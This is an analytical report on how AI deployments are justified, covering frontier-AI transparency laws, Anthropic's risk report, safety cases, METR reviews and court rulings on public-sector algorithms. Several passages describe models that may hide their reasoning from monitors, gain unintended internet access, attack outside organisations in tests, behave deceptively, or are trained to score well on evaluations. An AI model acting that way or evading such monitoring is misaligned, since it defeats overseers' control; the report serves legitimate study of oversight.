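California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses, the restrictions on it, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk, and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

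The framework also has to describe how the company uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A reader can therefore learn how the company makes these decisions in general and what it found out about a particular model. She may still have to guess why the company released it, because the law doesn't require reasons for a particular release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that its duties were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027, to give developers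 more time to comply.

The bill that New York legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To defend a release under that rule, a developer would have had to argue that the risk was reasonable, which courts usually judge partly by the purpose of taking it. Replacing the ban with disclosure requirements removed the clearest legal reason for developers in New York to write down such an argument.

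Unlike California, New York will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under its act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could in principle ask for more detail about release decisions. Congress may end both laws first, since the White House has urged it to override state rules on AI.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

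Anthropic published a trial version of its risk reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. The latest edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: models that work against people's interests (misalignment), models that automate AI research, and models that help make chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has gone through much of it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

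| Element of a justification | What the August 2026 report offers |
|---|---|
| The problem to solve | A section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company |
| Alternatives | The added risk from Anthropic's models, given that other companies have models too |
| Evidence | Tests, experience with earlier models, and records from monitoring staff use |
| Limits of use | Its strongest model, "Model 2", is for internal use |
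| Conditions for stopping | Risk thresholds, some of which the company reworded in this edition |
| Who decided and who disagreed | The review before internal use, and a critique by a Claude model |

The report is strongest on evidence. Its misalignment section makes eight numbered claims, lists ways they might be wrong, and gives an overall rating. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with several of the claims, thinks the company disclosed much that it could have withheld. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its title from one of the lapses.

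None of the eight claims is about benefits. A separate section covers benefits, but it concerns the company as a whole. Its argument may be good, but it would support releasing almost any model. Readers need an argument about the specific model to understand why it had to be released in a particular month, when another month of testing might have found a fault.

The report comes closest to weighing an alternative in its figure for added risk, which estimates how much worse off the world is because Anthropic's models exist alongside everybody else's. This comparison is fair for one company, but each of its competitors can make it too. If five companies each add little to the danger because the other four exist, all five can justify going ahead while the total danger grows. Anthropic also gives the absolute risk, so the comparison doesn't hide the total.

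The report raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes this to cybersecurity incidents in which three of the company's models attacked outside organisations during internal tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low" and raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The two accounts are compatible if the incidents made the company less sure of its own judgement, which would be a sensible reaction. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when similar trouble at OpenAI led it to review its records. This is awkward for a report that relies on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour.

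Thresholds are the closest thing in the report to a stopping condition, and Mowshowitz doubts that developers anywhere in the industry will stick to them. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if no threshold covers it. He thinks recent decisions have been good, given what the companies knew. But thresholds were supposed to mean that outsiders didn't have to rely on a company's judgement, and they still have to if the company rewrites its thresholds when they start to matter.

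The report's dissenter was a copy of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. It took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest. It also raised the concern that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on the measurement, a concern Mowshowitz shares. A critic with that much access is useful, but it has no power to delay anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

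### A safety case in numbers

Anthropic's numbered claims resemble a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers have long written safety cases. A safety case breaks its main conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can say exactly which claim she rejects.

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model as a coding assistant for six months, and will accept at most a one in 1,000 chance that the model seriously sabotages the company's work. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic splits each risk into the probability that a problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The developer can split its own risk in a similar way. The figures below are invented.

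| Claim | Evidence | If the model cannot hide its reasoning | If it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has an undetected tendency to sabotage | Behavioural tests, experience with earlier models | 2% | 10% |
| It would try something serious within six months | A trial with a small team | 10% | 10% |
| Monitors and reviewers would miss the attempt | Staged attacks on the monitoring | 20% | 60% |
| **Chance of serious sabotage** | **The three figures multiplied** | **0.04%** | **0.6%** |

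If the model cannot hide its reasoning, the chance is one in 2,500, well within the limit. If it can, the behavioural tests and the monitoring become much less reliable, and the chance rises to one in 167.

The developer does not know which column is right. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can hide its reasoning, the overall risk is 0.096 per cent and the case succeeds. At 11 per cent, the risk is 0.102 per cent and the case fails. The developer has no test that could distinguish 10 per cent from 11. More than half of the total risk comes from the column it thinks unlikely, so it should investigate whether the model can hide its reasoning rather than stage more attacks on the monitoring.

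Anthropic's report has the same weak point. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that the report presents only its misalignment argument this formally. The arguments about automated research and weapons are looser, so critics have fewer specific claims to challenge.

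OpenAI has also adopted the idea of safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear as models grow. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, sets out controls for research, staff use, customer use, and incidents. It introduces safety cases and requires a review each time a model moves from one of these stages to the next.

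The review before staff use may be the most valuable of these changes. An engineer who gives a new model access to the company's code has deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it. A rule that applies only to public release would not cover that decision.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that the evidence is ready for this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or disprove. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores may only show that the model learned in training to do well on the test. The invented case above supports her to some extent, because its arithmetic is exact but its inputs are guesses. Writing the guesses down still helps, because a critic who thinks that 2 per cent should be 20 per cent can show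 that the conclusion changes.

Even a perfect safety case would be only part of the justification for deploying a model, because it would show that using the model is safe enough but not that anyone needs it.

### Who checks the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the report's analytical rigour.

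Its verdict on misalignment in the August report was more favourable. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

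Anthropic can be right about the risk of its current model, but the same argument may not work for the next one. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that reason weakens with every improvement the company makes. Good safeguards would be a more durable reason. Under the EU's Code, a developer relying on limited capability would have to state the capability level at which its justification stops holding.

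METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November as its second review of the August report, again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold is a reason to act as if it has.

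The reviews differ in what METR could see and in what Anthropic could change.

| Check | What the evaluators had | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers, an interview, and ten business days of testing | Review and edit it, before METR signed off |
| METR on misalignment, October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact it |
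| METR on automated research, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could say so |
| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Access much like an employee's | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) says it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary before Anthropic edited it. In October, Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. Even an unused veto can affect what reviewers write, since they know the company could block a harsh report.

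Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, dropped the veto for METR's embedded team. The company wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company, would see that information and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot block their reports, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasizes that it can still require redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which may publish independently within the limits in the table.

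The redactions can be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason for secrecy than a software vendor has for hiding its error rate, because helping competitors move faster could itself be dangerous. Either way, an outside reader cannot check the conclusions against the evidence.

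METR's contract gave it the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When public authorities withhold parts of an algorithm's record, they could similarly have an independent reader confirm whether the missing parts would change the conclusion.

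Evaluators with this much access can question a developer and judge its answers, but they cannot stop a release, and they depend on the company for the access their work requires. A regulator that read their unredacted reports could act on the findings.

### How banks check their models

Banks faced a version of this problem long before chatbot developers did. They use models to price loans, estimate losses and decide whom to lend to, and a wrong model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk. The guidance set a pattern that AI developers have only partly followed.

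The guidance told banks to have each model validated, normally before use, by people who had not built it, would not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. The validators were to examine whether the model's design made sense, monitor its performance, and compare its predictions with what happened. If they found serious faults, the bank was to forbid or tightly restrict the model's use until they were fixed. The guidance called this "effective challenge" and said it required incentives, competence and influence.

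METR's embedded staff have the competence, and better incentives than the engineers whose work they assess, but they lack the influence. METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had in July and appeared 14 weeks after the date it covered, when Anthropic's staff were already using the strongest model heavily. A bank that followed the guidance would normally have reviewed the model before using it. The assessment of Mythos 5.1 did come before release, but it relied heavily on information from the company.

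AI developers are ahead of banks in having outsiders publicly review some of their models. A bank's validators are usually its own employees and report to its managers and supervisors, so the public does not see their work. METR, which evaluates AI models, is separate from the developers and publishes its findings.

Bank models are also easier to validate. A bank that predicts that 3 per cent of its borrowers will default can count the defaults a year later and correct the model. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 2,500 learns almost nothing from a year without one. Validation can therefore prove less for the developer, but it should still happen before the model is in use. Independent reviewers can test the monitoring beforehand by staging attacks and counting how many it misses.

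### Models that companies held back

A company has no real release process if it cannot decide against a release, so decisions to delay or withhold a model are useful evidence. Several have come to light since August 2026. OpenAI first slowed its release of Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised.

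OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to tell whether the new model was better or the company had lowered its standard. Publishing them side by side would turn a refusal to release a model into a precedent that the company would later have to follow or explain away.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He gave a reason and a condition for resuming, which is more than most deployers provide. The condition would be easier to check if it included a figure, such as the share of forbidden requests that the filters must stop in a test run by outsiders.

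The reasons for keeping Model 2 inside the company are less clear. Axios quotes the risk report as saying that Anthropic had no current plans to release it. Mowshowitz could only suggest that the model might be too specialised, too dangerous to sell, or likely to help competitors catch up. Each explanation has different implications for the next model. If Model 2 is too dangerous to sell, customers should expect more refusals. If it is merely specialised, the decision not to release it has little to do with safety.

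California and EU rules don't require a developer that decides against releasing a model to explain that decision to the public. California's public report is due when a developer releases a model, and the EU's Model Report is due when a developer puts one on the market. California also requires large developers to summarize the risks from internal use, but those summaries go to the state's emergency services office, not the public.

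A developer that decides not to release a model may still use it internally. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Withholding the model keeps it away from criminals but does less to reduce the danger of the model itself causing harm, because, according to the risk report, such a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company.

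## How courts and auditors test the reasons given

Someone who takes a public body to court can make it defend its decision to use an AI system, although the judge will examine only part of the defence. Reasons are easier to withhold outside court, where Anthropic can decline to explain why it has not released Model 2 and a British government department can leave a field in its register entry blank.

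In the fraud example, a judge could ask whether any law lets the department check claims with a model. If the model intrudes on a right such as privacy, she could also ask whether the intrusion is necessary and whether the benefit justifies it. She could check whether officials considered everything the law required them to, such as the effect on ethnic minorities, and whether the reasons they give her are the ones they acted on. She would not normally ask whether the department should have chosen the simple rule. An English judge can strike down a choice as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it, and a model that recovers more than it costs would easily pass that test.

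### Facial recognition in South Wales

In 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of software that scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. Over about 50 deployments it may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police had no interest in. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had captured his face twice in Cardiff, sued the force. He lost in 2019, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*.

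The force had local policies, a DPIA and an equality assessment, but no clear rules on whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The judges held that this left officers too much discretion, so the intrusion on privacy was not "in accordance with the law".

The DPIA failed as a result. In it, the force had assumed that its use of the cameras respected the right to privacy, so it had not assessed the risks from its officers' discretion. The judges rejected some of Bridges's other criticisms of the document. If the force had had clear rules on watchlists and locations, they might have accepted much the same DPIA.

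The force had more to show on the equality ground. The public sector equality duty requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had done an initial assessment in April 2017 and never followed it up. In court it relied on a police officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct. Only 18 per cent of alerts about women were correct, compared with 34 per cent of alerts about men, but many of the false alerts about women had matched the same two faces, and the officer saw no bias. The judges replied that nobody could measure bias without knowing who had passed the cameras and triggered no alert.

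The software's supplier would not release details of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force from its own duty to find out whether the software was biased. They also rejected the argument that it was enough for an officer to check every match, since people misidentify faces too. They thought a trial made it more important to gather the information, because the authority could still act on it then. The force lost because it had not taken reasonable steps to check for bias, even though the judges had seen no clear evidence of any.

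Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the potentially great benefits against the impact on him, which they thought minor, and held that a slight intrusion does not become weightier because other people experience it too. This approach favours deployers because it leaves out the total harm. In the fraud example, the harm to each honest claimant may be trivial, but the combined harm to everyone wrongly flagged may outweigh the model's benefits.

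The court declared that South Wales Police had broken the law, and both sides agreed that no other remedy was needed. Nobody ordered the force to stop using live facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software in 2023, and the force still uses the technology.

### A secret risk model in the Netherlands

The Dutch system SyRI linked government files on the residents of chosen neighbourhoods and reported people whose records suggested benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that these categories would exclude.

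To justify SyRI, the Dutch state could point to a statute, papers explaining it to parliament, and a data protection impact assessment. In court it added estimates of the size of the problem, including €153 million of social security fraud. The claimants, a group of civil society organisations led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, replied that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The judges still accepted the need for the system, holding that human rights law did not require the state to show beforehand that it worked. On this reasoning, a department can justify a tool by the size of a problem without showing that the tool reduces it.

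The state lost because it kept SyRI's risk model secret. It argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. It also said that the model was a simple decision tree that inspectors had validated, but the judges could not check either statement. They also could not tell whether SyRI was associating poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, which was a real danger because the state had used it only in what it called problem districts.

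Each participating agency judged for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent body reviewed the project as a whole. The state had not done a data protection impact assessment for each project, even though there had been only five since the law took effect. It relied instead on the assessment it had made for the legislation, which predated the GDPR. The court's official summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, calls the system "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

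The judges ruled that the SyRI provisions did not bind the claimants or the people they represented. But they refused to order the state to disclose the risk model, so the case ended without settling whether SyRI could find fraud. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that the government did not appeal and that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case.

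Dutch judges had earlier allowed authorities to select people for checks by comparing a limited set of data against objective criteria. The simple rule in the fraud example, which compares declared earnings with tax records, looks much more like that method than like SyRI.

### Kenya's missing assessment

Kenya's Huduma card, a digital identity card rather than an AI system, is the clearest example of judges halting a deployment over a missing document. The government collected people's personal and biometric data nationwide in 2019 and announced the cards in November 2020 without carrying out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In its defence, it argued that the Data Protection Act had come into force only after it had collected the data.

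In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the High Court of Kenya quashed the government's decision to issue Huduma identity cards and ordered it to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing the data. The government had argued that the Data Protection Act did not apply because the data was collected before the act was passed. The judge rejected this because the right to privacy was already in the constitution, and the act only put it into effect. He also let the Katiba Institute, a constitutional research group, bring the case although it had no data of its own at stake. When a system's effects show only across many people, this kind of standing lets a group challenge the deployment without finding an individual with a suitable complaint.

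Kenya's government asked appeal judges to suspend the orders against its Huduma Namba identity card. They refused, finding that the government was already complying, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*. The High Court then blocked the next identity scheme, Maisha Namba, because the government had again not done a data protection impact assessment, according to the newsletter item *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba for lack of DPIA*. The judge in the Huduma case did not have to decide whether Kenya needed the card. Quashing a rollout is a severe remedy, but a government can avoid it by doing the assessment first.

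### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

English judges next considered AI in public decision-making more than five years after the Bridges ruling, according to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon. The case concerned London's Metropolitan Police. In February 2024 its cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He sued together with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

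By then the Metropolitan Police had the rules that South Wales had lacked. Its September 2024 policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where officers have intelligence that a wanted person will be present. To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons, scores each one on three years of crime data, and selects the top quarter in each command area. It can also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective.

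In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice dismissed a claim against a police policy on facial recognition. The judges were satisfied that the policy prevented arbitrary decisions and required officers to assess proportionality before each deployment. They excluded expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness because the case was about whether the policy was lawful, not the merits of facial recognition.

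Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the ruling left much undecided. The claimants had not argued that the cameras were unnecessary or disproportionate, and they did not rely on the equality duty, on which South Wales Police had lost. They suspected that officers had reused a watchlist at a different location, but the judges were reviewing the policy, not how officers applied it. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the issue speculative. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

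Two months later the force announced that it would put cameras on street furniture such as lampposts in the West End and Soho. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed similar cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. No judge has decided the central question about the deployment, which is whether one arrest is worth scanning 2,700 faces.

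Documenting a decision can protect an authority in court, as a ruling about a different technology shows. The Metropolitan Police adopted a policy of deleting WhatsApp messages despite cautionary reports from bodies including the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection. Solicitors Journal's *High Court upholds Met Police WhatsApp deletion policy* reports that the judge rejected a claim that this decision was unreasonable, because the force had engaged with the warnings and amended its data protection impact assessment in response. Judges are much more likely to rule against an authority that ignored a warning than one that considered it and disagreed.

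That division of labour is defensible because judges have no staff to test software, and voters can remove a minister but not a judge. But it means an official who carefully records poor reasons may be safer than one who had good reasons and wrote nothing down. In the fraud example, a department could probably still choose the model over the simple rule if it recorded that it valued the extra overpayments more.

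The way staff use a system can also decide a case. Austria's employment service uses an algorithm, AMAS, to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the Federal Administrative Court upheld it because advisers interviewed each person, were trained to make their own assessment and could correct the score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lost a case over a much simpler program that automatically approved landlords' requests to take money from tenants' Universal Credit. *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful* reports that the department deducted £500 from a tenant who was in dispute with his landlord over repairs, and that officials did not have to ask him first.

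France may provide a harder test. In October 2024 a coalition of campaign groups asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to rule on the algorithm that the family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to score benefit recipients. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) gives the groups' side. The national human rights ombudsman supported the charge of discrimination in an opinion to the court. CNAF published the algorithm's source code in January 2026, while the case was pending, so it can no longer lose simply for keeping the system secret, as the Dutch state did. The groups have also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, they say, recognised the discriminatory effects. If so, the court will have to judge an agency that knew about the harm and kept using the algorithm, which is harder than judging whether it had checked for harm.

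### Reasoned decisions in American law

American federal judges can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's 1981 decision to cancel a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had reasoned that manufacturers would mostly fit automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court found this inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. The Court sent the decision back, and in 1984 the agency issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection.

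The Supreme Court listed the faults that usually make a decision arbitrary. An agency that chose the fraud model could commit any of them.

| Fault | How it might arise with the fraud model |
|---|---|
| Relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider | The agency bought the model to meet a target for using AI |
| Entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem | It never estimated how many honest claimants the model would flag |
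| Giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence | It says the model beats its caseworkers, but its own pilot found the opposite |
| Giving an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of view | It says no honest claimant can lose money because staff review each flag, although payments stop before the review |

Judges look at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and they will not accept better ones its lawyers think of later. To rely on new reasons, the agency has to make a new decision. This is stricter than the standard Babic and colleagues accept for judicial opinions. Under OMB's M-25-21, an agency that has compared its high-impact system with the existing process has to put the comparison in writing, which would give a challenger useful material.

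Courts applying this standard will still uphold some bad choices. An agency that considered the simple rule and plausibly explained why it preferred the model would probably win even if most experts disagreed.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A justification can be complete and still be false. *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019) arose from Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it.

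The Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the authority to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and that the evidence could support his choice. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the evidence "tells a story that does not match the explanation the Secretary gave". Lawyers call a false reason like this a pretext. The government printed the census forms without the question.

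The equivalent for AI would be an agency that says it bought a model to find fraud, when emails show that it had already promised the contract to a vendor and asked its fraud team for a reason. This would be hard to prove, because judges normally see only the file the agency compiles and look beyond it only on strong evidence of bad faith. In the census case, the government had added thousands of pages of internal material to the file during the litigation.

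A stated reason is not a pretext just because the agency had other reasons it didn't state, as long as the stated one is genuine. A department that wants both to find overpayments and to look modern could cite only the overpayments, even if the wish to look modern persuaded the minister.

### Why most choices never reach a judge

People who challenge a US agency in court usually need a final agency action, meaning a step that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. Choosing software to sort cases can look like an internal matter, in which case the final action is the refusal of one person's benefit. A judge can correct that refusal without considering why the agency uses the software. Agencies also have wide discretion over how they spend their budgets and which possible offenders they pursue, and they could argue that selecting claims to check falls within that discretion.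 Losing bidders have the right to challenge the purchase, but they complain about how the agency scored their bids, not about how the winning system affects claimants.

State law sometimes offers a way around this. In 2018 an Arkansas judge barred the state from using an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care, because officials had adopted it without the public notice and comment that state law required for new rules. Treating the algorithm as a rule allowed the judge to review the deployment itself, though the defect was again procedural.

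In England, a claimant must normally start a judicial review promptly, and within three months at most. Someone who finds a system in a public register a year after its launch may have to wait until it affects her before she can sue. Private companies are mostly not subject to judicial review. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination or misuse of her data, but no general rule requires the employer to show that it chose its software for good reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks.

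### What the Robodebt inquiry found

Judges can also fail to learn what happened inside a department when a case ends before anyone has to explain. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, accepting that averaged income could not support the debt, and it later settled the group lawsuit. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 thought senior officials should have known that the method was unlawful, but he did not think the evidence before him proved that they did. He thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

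A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, also knew of the view that the law would have to change. But the proposal that reached the cabinet indicated that no new law was needed and did not make clear that the scheme would use averaging. Holmes concluded that the proposal had misled ministers.

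The warnings continued after the launch. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against the method in individual cases. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite them. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that again found averaging unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had examined the scheme in 2017 without establishing that it was illegal.

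Anyone who read only the official file would have seen a measure with cabinet approval and an ombudsman's report. The missing reasons were in emails, drafts and earlier versions of the cabinet papers. Unlike in the census case, the deception was more about the authority for the scheme than its purpose, since the government did want to recover money.

Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her inquiry could not cancel a debt or stop a scheme, and the government had already abandoned averaging more than three years before she reported. But claimants used the inquiry's evidence to reopen their settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

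### What auditors find when they ask for the file

Auditors can choose a system without waiting for somebody to sue, ask for the assessment, and report to parliament if the department has none.

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that only three met the court's basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur. *Focus on AI in central government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (Australian National Audit Office, 2025) found that, for 74 per cent of the AI models in use, the tax office had not completed the data ethics assessment that its own policy required.

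For its report *Facial Recognition Technology*, the US Government Accountability Office (2021) asked federal law enforcement agencies about their use of the technology. Fourteen had used systems belonging to other organisations, such as state police forces and private companies, and 13 of those did not track which ones their employees used. One agency first told the auditors that its staff used no such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. An agency in that position has no justification to give, because nobody with authority decided to use the systems.

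Like the court rulings, these findings mostly concern missing documents. A missing assessment is easy to establish and hard for an agency to dispute, whereas an auditor who calls an assessment wrong has to know the subject better than the agency. Auditors still have more freedom than judges to challenge what an assessment says. By law, Britain's National Audit Office may not question the merits of a policy's objectives, but it may examine whether a department pursues them economically, efficiently and effectively. It could therefore ask whether the DWP's Universal Credit advances model saves more than it costs, which the department has declined to say, though it could not object to the department's wish to reduce fraud.

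## Whether having to give reasons stops risky deployments

Courts and auditors usually examine a system after it has started work, when it may already have hurt people. A duty to justify deployments would be more useful if it stopped bad systems before launch. In the fraud example, the official writing the case for the model might notice that the simple rule does just as well, and drop the idea. A reviewer with the power to refuse might do so. A journalist might read the case and cause an outcry. Or the department's lawyers might warn that a judge will one day see the file.

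Having to give reasons could stop a risky deployment in several ways, each of which depends on something different. An official has to be willing to change her mind, a reviewer needs authority, a journalist needs access, and lawyers have to believe that somebody will sue. Some of the best evidence comes from psychology and environmental law, where researchers have spent decades studying the effects of having to give reasons.

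### Whether officials think harder

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how people make judgments and choices when they know they will have to justify them. People reason most carefully and even-handedly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to someone whose views they don't know. Since they can't guess what would please that person, they try to anticipate what a reasonable critic might say. It also helps if the person is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has a legitimate reason to ask.

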